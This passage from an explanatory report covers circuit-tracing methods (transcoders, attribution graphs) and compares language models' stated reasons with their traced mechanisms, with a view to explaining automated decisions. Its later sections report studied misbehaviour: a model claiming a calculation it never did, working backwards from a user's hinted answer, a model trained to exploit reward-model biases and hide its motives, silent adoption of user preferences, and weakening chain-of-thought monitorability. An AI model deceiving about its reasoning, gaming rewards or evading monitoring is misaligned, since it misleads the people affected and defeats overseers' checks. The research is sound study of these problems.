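*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) identifies this as an old mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's summary, the researchers split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic extended the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and again found interpretable features.

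### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present at one point in a model, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder is better suited to tracing that computation because it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, also using only a few features at a time. An analyst can then replace the MLP with the transcoder and follow the features from one layer to the next.

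Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For layer l, the calculation is:

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗa₁ + D₂→ₗa₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗaₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream, Eₗ contains the encoder's weights, and aₗ contains the activations of the layer's features. JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The weights Dₖ→ₗ determine what the features of layer k contribute to layer l, and ŷₗ is the predicted MLP output. The training objective again combines reconstruction error, summed over all layers, with a sparsity penalty.

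Writing to several layers makes the diagrams shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. This is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues concede that it can misrepresent the model. The separate transcoders had shown Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer diagram omitted this interaction.

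The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

### Building an attribution graph

The method turns a prompt and its answer into an attribution graph in seven steps:

1. Replace the model's MLPs with the cross-layer transcoder. This gives a "replacement model" made of features instead of neurons.
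2. Freeze the attention patterns, so that every head attends exactly where it did when the original model processed the prompt. Also freeze the factors by which the model rescales its vectors between layers, a step called normalisation.
3. Add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce at each layer and token position. The replacement now has the same activations and logits as the original model on this prompt.
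4. Calculate how much each token, feature and error node contributed to each later feature and to the answer. These contributions are the edges of the graph.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that had little influence on the answer.
6. Group features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes", and label them.
7. Test the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model.

Freezing attention and normalisation makes step 4 straightforward, because the influence of one feature on another becomes linear. The edge from a source s to a target t is the source's activation multiplied by a weight:

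edge from s to t = aₛ × wₛ→ₜ

The weight is the sum of all the direct routes from s to t, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives input from a "Texas" feature with activation 2 and weight 0.6, a "say a capital" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.4, and an error node that contributes 0.3. The edges are 1.2, 1.2 and 0.3, so the total input is 2.7. If the threshold of the "say Austin" feature is 2, the feature is active. Without the "Texas" feature, its input would be 1.5 and it would be inactive.

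The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes while lowering the explained share of the behaviour by a fifth, but hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers group them. In one prompt, the model had to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and three features responded to "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. The researchers treated the three as one because only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt.

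Error nodes would make the replacement's output match the original's in step 3 even if the transcoder were very poor, so the perfect match is no evidence that the two work alike. Without error nodes, the match is much looser. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in a smaller, 18-layer model with a 10-million-feature transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same only half the time on prompts that weren't too easy to predict. The graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and the tests in step 7 have to support it.

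### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. It is hard to tell which by changing the prompt, because a model that had memorised such sentences would also answer "Sacramento" if the prompt mentioned Oakland.

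In the attribution graph, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. The "Texas" features and the capital-name features then activated "say Austin" features, which raised the logit of "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model appeared to use the path through "Texas" and the shortcut at the same time.

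The researchers tested this by inhibiting one group at a time, setting its features to a negative multiple of their original activations. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly changed "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to give answers that were not capitals. They had chosen the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the explanation to fit the results.

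In the most convincing test, the researchers swapped the features for one state with those for another. They ran the prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Then, on the original prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Swapping in places other than US states also changed the answer, but the researchers had to activate the features for those places more strongly.

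A saliency map for this prompt could at best show that "Dallas" and "capital" mattered. The swap shows that an intermediate step can control the result even when it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a discrimination case, that step could be an inference about someone's origin from their postcode. A person who knew about the inference could object to it specifically, and an expert could test whether removing it changed the decision.

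The explanation, that the model identified the state as Texas and then named its capital, is also short enough for almost anyone to use. The test does not measure how much the shortcut contributed in the original run, and reversing a group of features is a much larger disturbance than anything in that run. "Texas" clearly had a causal role, but saying that the model answered "Austin" only because it had inferred "Texas" would overstate the evidence.

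### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for a rhyming couplet that began with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Language models produce one token at a time, so the researchers expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

The graph traced "rabbit" back to the newline token before the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at that token, before the model had written any of the line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they suppressed the features for both words and added a "green" feature from another poem, the probability of the last word changed only if they intervened at the newline.

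The planned word also influenced the words before it. In a graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, and suppressing "rabbit" changed the wording that led up to the rhyme. When the researchers injected planned words in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model did not always plan.

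This matters for explanations because a model may have settled on a conclusion before it writes the sentences that seem to lead to it. But assuming this of every model would be risky. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They distinguish forward planning, in which an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word, from backward planning, in which the same representation also makes the model choose earlier words that fit.

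One of their tasks was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an". All five models usually chose "a" when it was correct, but only the largest chose "an" more than 80% of the time when that was correct. The two smallest always chose "a". In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and promoted "an". Removing such features made the models worse at choosing "an", while multiplying them by five corrected many of the errors, including those of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

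When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions on these features with all other features frozen, the effects were much weaker. The planned word therefore influenced the article partly through intermediate features, as "Texas" influenced "Austin", and not only by directly raising the logit of "an".

For rhymes, the Qwen-3 models used a different mechanism from the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Near the end of the second line, features signaling that the line was about to end caused attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve its sound. Changing the features for that sound made the larger models use a new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words they wrote before it fitted the new rhyme no better than the original words did, so the models showed forward planning but little sign of backward planning. In a few couplets, the largest models seemed to prepare a short phrase,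 with a "night" feature active before they wrote "in the night".

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation*, tested still more directly whether the newline matters in small models, using four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters and publicly available cross-layer transcoders. When Jacopin injected a word at the newline, the models usually put it at the start of the next line instead of the end. With one of the transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, this happened in 703 of 720 lines. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", starts with the injected word but keeps the poem's original rhyme.

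This failure might have come from choosing the wrong features, since Jacopin could not find the plan-like features that Lindsey and colleagues had used. To rule that out, Jacopin also replaced Gemma's entire internal state at the newline with the state from a poem that was identical except for its rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement, and the difference could easily be chance. Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition, not a refutation, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is much larger than these models.

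As a control, the study also tested random features. These had their greatest effect at the same position as the rhyme features, the last token before the rhyme, although the effect was far smaller. So when an intervention works at only one position, that may just be where any intervention has the most influence. This does not easily explain the result in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the effective position was a whole line earlier. But nobody outside Anthropic has been able to repeat that experiment from start to finish, because both the model and its transcoder are closed.

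### How often it works, and how completely

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample". A court, unlike a researcher, can't choose only the cases where the method works. If the same rate applied to complaints, about three in four people who complained would get no useful explanation from this method.

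The successful cases also take time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts with only tens of words. An application file or a long conversation contains thousands of words.

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from tokens and features instead of error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the answer. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the answer that travels along paths from the prompt that pass only through features. Both range from 0 to 1.

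The replacement score is stricter because errors accumulate along a path. Suppose a token activates one feature, which activates a second, which activates a third, which raises the logit of the answer. If the three features and the logit each receive 90% of their input from the previous step and 10% from an error node, the completeness score is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

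Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for one graph of the 18-layer model. With separate transcoders for each layer, completeness was 0.78, but replacement was only 0.37. In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues compared four kinds of cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model.

| Transcoder | Active features per token | Replacement score | Completeness score |
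|---|---|---|---|
| Learned thresholds (JumpReLU) | 452 | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Same number of features in every layer | 360 | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Number of features shared across a batch of tokens | 289 | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Number of features shared across layers | 360 | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The last design, their own, selects the 360 strongest features for each token from all layers together. Its advantage is modest. Its replacement score is 0.617, so about 38% of the influence on the answer still starts at error nodes, which nobody can interpret. This is a serious problem for the requirement that an explanation include everything decisive.

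The averages may also be higher than they would be for disputed decisions, because Zhuo and colleagues calculated them on 100 prompts for which the model had predicted the correct next token, and people who complain about a decision usually think it was wrong. Simplifying a graph lowers its score further. For one of Ameisen and colleagues' acronym prompts, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Reducing it to 55 nodes, the default setting, lowered the score to 0.70, and reducing it to 27 lowered the score to 0.58. The researchers did not score the hand-drawn summaries that readers see, which are simpler still.

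A high score also cannot show that the features interact as they do in the original model. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the 18-layer model and compared the effects on later features with what the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graphs contain real information. The effects of a disturbance in the replacement model and in the original were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably over several layers.

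Some of the confirming experiments are also weaker tests than they seem. The researchers often changed a whole group of features at once and chose the range of layers that had the largest effect. Within that range, their technique guarantees that the features' direct effects agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's answer, such as a switch to "Sacramento", as the most important evidence.

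Lange and colleagues discussed a further weakness of cross-layer transcoders in the 2026 post *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*. A feature in an early layer can write to all later layers with little extra training penalty, so training may place a calculation in an earlier layer than the one where the model performs it. Zhuo and colleagues' results fit this concern. Their transcoder used an average of 13.8 features in the third layer and only 0.9 in the last. It rebuilt the last layer's output largely from features in earlier layers.

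### Why attention went where it did

Because the method freezes attention, the original graphs show what information a head moved but not why it attended to that token. Sometimes that reason is the whole explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph shows only that the first "Sally" led to the second. When the model chose option B in a multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer to the letter B and not to anything that made B correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in such cases.

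Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this problem in July 2025. As explained earlier, a head's attention score depends on the vectors at two positions and a matrix, W_QK. If a sparse autoencoder describes both vectors as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score(i, j) ≈ Σₘ Σₙ fₘfₙ(dₘᵀ W_QK dₙ)

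Here m runs over the features at position i and n over those at position j. Each term shows how much one pair of features increased or decreased the head's attention to that position. The exact score also includes constant terms and the autoencoder's errors.

For "Aunt Sally", an earlier head had marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt, and later heads matched features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed these features from what the later heads could match, the model predicted other typical names for aunts instead of "Sally". They had to change about 3 to 10% of all the heads, probably because other heads took over when only a few were changed, as the backup heads had in GPT-2 small.

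In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to the option with "correct answer" features, and moving those features to another option changed the model's answer. But the researchers couldn't fully trace how the model recognised 1945 as the end of the Second World War, because error nodes hid the relevant inputs.

Kamath and colleagues studied how the model answers whether a banana is yellow. They found that some attention heads responded when the object and the colour matched, and others responded when they did not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the features these heads used changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence for the method one might expect, in which the model recalls a banana's colour and compares it with the one in the question.

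This work still does not fully explain attention. A head divides its attention among all available tokens, so explaining why it attends mostly to one may require showing why it attends less to the others. Researchers have to look for those reasons by hand. The new graphs also use sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so influences that pass through an MLP are no longer linear and may hold only for small changes. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) offers another way to divide attention scores among features and measures how much of a score remains unexplained.

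### Errors, silent features and single prompts

Error nodes can hide almost everything when a prompt is unusual. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Transcoders learn from typical text, which is a particular weakness for investigations because they often concern unexpected inputs.

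The graphs also show only active features, although a decision can depend on an inactive one. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and these are active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. If the name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person, this suppression can lead it to invent an answer. An investigator would want to know why those features were inactive, but the graph would not include them.

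To find such features, the researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up person, Michael Batkin, and focused on features active for at least one of the two. This works if the investigator already suspects what is missing. Without such a hypothesis, there is no simple way to find the important features among tens of millions of inactive ones.

An attribution graph is valid for only one prompt. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint publication from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) compare it to an "execution trace", a record of one run of a program. A graph can show how the model reached "Austin" but not how it stores facts in general, and a graph of one addition may miss the model's general method for adding. This would be an advantage for CK, since she asked about her own case. To find out whether a lender's model generally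 treats applicants fairly, an authority would need many graphs and a way to combine them.

Combining explanations of different decisions is difficult because the features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and looked for a feature active in all twelve, but found none. A feature in one explanation may therefore be absent from another, even when a person would say both decisions were made for the same reason.

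### Replications on open models

In May 2025, Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research, an interpretability organisation. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released its own software, and Goodfire built a version for internal use. By the time *The Circuits Research Landscape* appeared, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website.

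The Dallas result was among the first to be replicated in another model. In Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker model, "Texas" features again came before "say Austin" features, alongside shortcuts that went straight from Dallas to Austin. *ADAG* (2026), which tests a way to describe such graphs automatically, examined a similar question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Steering a group of features labelled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" with a probability of 52.7%, while "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Steering a group related to capital cities made "Texas" the answer with a probability of 93.4%. Many other groups had labels about different states but hardly affected the answer, which is a good reason to test a group before citing it as a cause.

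Goodfire applied the method to GPT-2 and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. Some features promoted larger numbers only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and others promoted larger numbers regardless of the year. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help make the answer larger. The result differed somewhat from an earlier circuit for the same task, partly because many of the features responded to very few inputs. The sparsity of transcoders may encourage such narrow features, according to the joint publication.

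These replications show that the method works outside Anthropic and that some mechanisms recur in unrelated models. They don't confirm the published graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. To check one of those graphs, an opposing expert would need access to the model's weights and to the 30-million-feature transcoder, or enough access and computing power to train a new transcoder.

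## Models' stated reasons compared with their mechanisms

A language model asked why it gave an answer will reply in plain language within seconds. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If these accounts were accurate, CK would have the few sentences she needed, and nobody would have to spend hours on an attribution graph. In a few cases, researchers have compared such accounts with the steps they traced inside the model.

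### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model computes 36 + 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum and the other determines its last digit.

| Step | Path for the size | Path for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | One number is near 57 | One number ends in 9 |
| Look up a combination | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
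| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

Of all the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two results together give the right answer.

The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active in texts that contain no visible sum. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998, which is good evidence that the feature controls the last digit.

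The researchers then asked the model for the sum in one word. It answered "95", and they asked how it got there. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. But a graph of the answer "95" in this conversation contained the same features as before. The model's account is partly right, because it does combine the 6 and the 9. But nothing in the graph corresponds to the carried 1, and the first digit comes from an estimate of the whole sum.

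Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how models learn. A model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, while its method of adding develops separately as training rewards correct predictions. Its explanation is therefore roughly what a person would have said. Checking the explanation would not reveal that the model used a different method, because carrying the 1 also gives the correct answer, 95. Similarly, a model that refused a loan could cite income and debts, as a loan officer would, even if something else had caused the refusal.

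### Working backwards from a hint

The model explained its addition only after it had answered. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the model could use it to reach that answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku to see whether the model did so.

In the honest example, the model had to work out the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it computing the square root of 64 and getting 8, as its written reasoning implied.

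The other two examples required the cosine of 23423, which the model can't calculate directly. In one, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, so the model was probably guessing, but the researchers could not rule out that their method had missed one.

In the last example, the user claimed to have worked out the problem by hand and gotten 4. The solution required multiplying a cosine by 5, and the model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives the user's answer. According to the graph, the model got 0.8 from the user's 4 and the 5 it was about to multiply by, since 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Unlike in the honest example, the intermediate result depended on the answer it was supposed to support rather than on the numbers in the problem, although the written reasoning looked like an ordinary calculation in both cases.

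Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8, as the graph predicted. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning for the cosine consistently ended at the number the user suggested. For the square root, the model sometimes second-guessed itself but always arrived at the correct answer.

Anyone who can rerun the model can vary the hint like this without examining the model's internals. The graph adds information about the step through which the hint had its effect. It doesn't show why the model used the hint, because the method freezes attention. Lindsey and colleagues also chose these prompts with a clear idea of what they would find, which an investigator usually lacks.

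### Wrong answers to harmful questions

A model's answer can also mislead about what the model represents internally. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues studied this using 129 questions with two answer options each. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when a statement before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer.

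One possible explanation was that the harmful context changed which answer the model represented as correct. To test this, the researchers checked which option activated Claude 3.5 Haiku's "correct answer" features. The activation was weaker than before, but in 93% of cases it was still stronger on the correct option. They left the other 7% for later work.

The problem had to arise in the attention itself, because the attention heads that Kamath and colleagues had found to pick out the correct option often attended more to the wrong one. If the model had selected the correct option as usual and a later component had reversed the choice, these heads would still have favoured the correct option.

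The researchers therefore examined the pairs of features that make up these heads' attention scores. Normally, a feature for needing an answer pairs with the "correct answer" features and raises the correct option's score. When the purpose was harmful, a refusal feature was also active, and it lowered that score by pairing with features that detect harm. This effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random feature pairs. The refusal feature had almost no effect through the "correct answer" features.

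In a made-up example, the correct option gets +4 from the normal pairing and −3 from the harmful one, for a total of 1. The wrong option gets +1.5 and activates no harm features, so the head attends mostly to it. Without the refusal feature, the scores would be 4 and 1.5, and the head would attend mostly to the correct option.

The researchers tested this by steering against the refusal feature, which they call "refuse and redirect" because it is usually active when the model declines a request and offers an alternative. Accuracy rose to 93%. They got the same effect by changing the feature only where some middle-layer heads used it.

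Other interventions supported this explanation less clearly. Weakening the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answers, though strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The parts of the activations that the features did not capture also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers had not worked out. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. Even so, the evidence that one feature causes most of these errors is strong, because intervening on that feature changed the original model's answers on a set of questions.

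Someone who saw only the wrong letters would conclude that the model did not know the answers. An investigator deciding whether a harmful error came from ignorance or from safety training would need to know that the model did know them. The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, answered every question correctly even with the harmful statements. The researchers don't know whether the later training created the mechanism or extended an existing one.

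A smaller example appeared in the August issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "I don't know!" when it was told that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27, but gave the correct answer, 3√3, when told that it was a graduate student. In the graph, "preschool student" activated features for young children, then features for speaking as a child, which promoted "I don't know". The claim of ignorance came from the role, although a feature for difficult problems also contributed.

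### What a few traces can establish

Sometimes the trace supports the stated reason. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, although the prompt never mentioned it. When the researchers inhibited these features, the model chose decreased appetite instead, which would suggest a problem with the gallbladder or bile ducts.

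These cases show that a model's explanation can be true or false, but they can't show how often either happens, because the researchers selected a handful of prompts on which their method had worked.

A conflict between an explanation and a graph could also mean that the graph is wrong, since the replacement model of Ameisen and colleagues is an approximation. A graph is stronger evidence that a step happened than that one didn't. In the cosine example, changing the features for "4" and "5" in the original model changed its answer, so the hint had an effect. In the addition example, it is less certain that the model didn't carry, since the error nodes could contain part of the calculation.

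Training can also make a model conceal its reasons. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and penalised it for mentioning those biases. As a result, the model hid its motives when asked, and a denial from it would have been worthless as evidence. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the biases in the model's graphs. Inhibiting these features reduced the probability that the model would add an unrequested rhyme to a poem, one of the biased behaviours, from about 48% to 12%.

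### How often models mention what influenced them

To estimate how often a model's reasoning omits an influence, researchers use tests they can run thousands of times. They usually add a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

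*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The share also varied by kind of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to a user's opinion and 35.5% for those that appealed to consistency.

These rates depend on how researchers score the text. Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The percentages are rough, but for several models they are so low that the scoring method alone is unlikely to explain them.

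The final answer a user sees may be less informative than the chain of thought. By a simple keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought in Young's data acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap in more detail. A company that keeps the chains of thought but sends customers only the final answers could have information about a decision that the customers never receive.

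Real systems rarely receive hints as obvious as a professor's opinion, but they may pick up someone's preferences from emails or notes they retrieve during a task. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested such cues with 15 open models. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the material revealed whether the user was liberal or conservative. The researchers put the same material in either the user's message or a tool result, and either summarised the preference or left the model to infer it.

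They measured how often an answer followed the preference while the reasoning contained no decision to do so:

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

Silent adoption means following a preference without recording the decision. If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those record the decision, the silent adoption rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. In all 15 models, silent adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the preference came through a tool. Models were also less likely to record the decision when they had to infer the preference.

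Some of these answers may have matched the preference by coincidence, since every question had only two sides. Gema and colleagues reduced this risk by counting only cases where the same model took no firm position without the material. They also instructed the models to attribute relevant information to its source, which narrowed the gap between messages and tools in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent adoption became more common for messages. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning made little difference.

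### Omissions and false reasons

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. Any short text must leave out much of what happens in a transformer, so an explanation that omits the hint may still accurately describe steps that played a part.

Researchers tested three small models whose written reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint influenced the answer. They then replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one setting 60%, so the written text had mattered in those cases. They also separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning, and found that some of the effect passed through the reasoning even when it didn't mention the hint. For example,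 a hint can lead a model to write arguments for the hinted option, which then support the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. For the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains of thought mentioned it reached almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the other two models. For hints hidden in the formatting, extra attempts hardly helped. Even if only one chain in eight mentioned the hint, the chance of finding at least one among 16 would still be 1 − (7/8)¹⁶, or about 88%. A person like CK receives only one explanation of one decision, and the other 15 chains would describe different runs.

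The distinction matters to researchers who want to know whether a model's written reasoning changes its output. It helps the person affected by the decision much less, because an explanation that leaves out the decisive influence is inadequate even if every sentence in it is true.

A model's written steps can also be irrelevant to its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step changed the likely answer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. The model chose the option suggested by a hint in 95% of cases, compared with 37% when the hint was left out. With the hint, most of its reasoning contained no step that made a substantial difference, because the hint had already largely settled the answer.

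### Experiments instead of explanations

A model might still have better information about itself than an outsider does. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking what would happen if someone edited the prompt. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program that picks random numbers, saying it would return values from 2 to 9 when the correct range was 2 to 11. The program called its two inputs "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 of 30 attempts to 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused it.

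The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of such edits, both on themselves and on each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that other model predicted its own. The researchers found no evidence that a model can use private access to its internal state, though Karvonen and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree on this. Training improved the predictions to about the level of a stronger model that read the same transcript.

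The researchers gave an AI agent the transcript and one of three tools that read a model's activations, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools made the agent's predictions more accurate than the transcript alone did. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. One tool's outputs contained an explicit statement of cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that had changed the behaviour. The researchers did not test circuit tracing, which is designed to recover such connections, or any tool that intervenes on the model.

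Investigating one behaviour by editing the prompt cost about $1 to $2, far cheaper than an attribution graph. It produces the what-if evidence that the CJEU said could be sufficient, but it can't reveal the procedure inside the model, and someone has to think of the right edit. The model's own explanation can suggest one. If the stated reason for refusing an applicant is irregular income, an expert can change the income in the prompt and see whether the model still refuses.

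### Written reasoning as evidence

On harder tasks, a model can use its chain of thought to work out the answer. It produces each token from the text before it, so it can write down an intermediate result and use it later. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this by altering a step in the reasoning. For example, if the original step says that someone with 5 apples buys 3 more and has 8, the altered step says that they buy 7 more and have 12. A model that continues with 12 is using the written step, while one that continues with 8 without comment is ignoring it. Other models notice the mistake and correct it. The study found that how models use the written steps depends on the difficulty of the task.

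Wrong answers also often develop while a model writes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that the wrong answer was fixed from the start in only 1 to 3% of responses from models without special training in reasoning, and in 12.4% of responses from the reasoning model. In the other responses, the text may contain the point where the reasoning went wrong.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective for detecting misconduct than monitoring only its actions and final outputs. Young cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Reading the reasoning helped much less with the subtler influences that Gema and colleagues studied. Their stronger monitor was given one transcript in which the answer followed a preference and one in which it did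 not. It could tell which was which about 71 to 73% of the time, and reading the reasoning improved this by at most 2 percentage points. Written reasoning can also mislead investigators, as the stated beliefs of Claude Mythos 5 did after a harmful run in 2026.

A chain of thought is still a record from the time of the decision, and a judge can read it without special training. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, called reasoning in human language a unique opportunity for safety. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) makes the legal argument that progress in AI must not reduce the ability to scrutinise it.

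Monitoring models through their chains of thought is becoming harder. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better basic training can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that later training can make them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI's researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, investigators who rely on saved chains of thought will learn less about what determined a decision.

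## Whether two analysts find the same circuit

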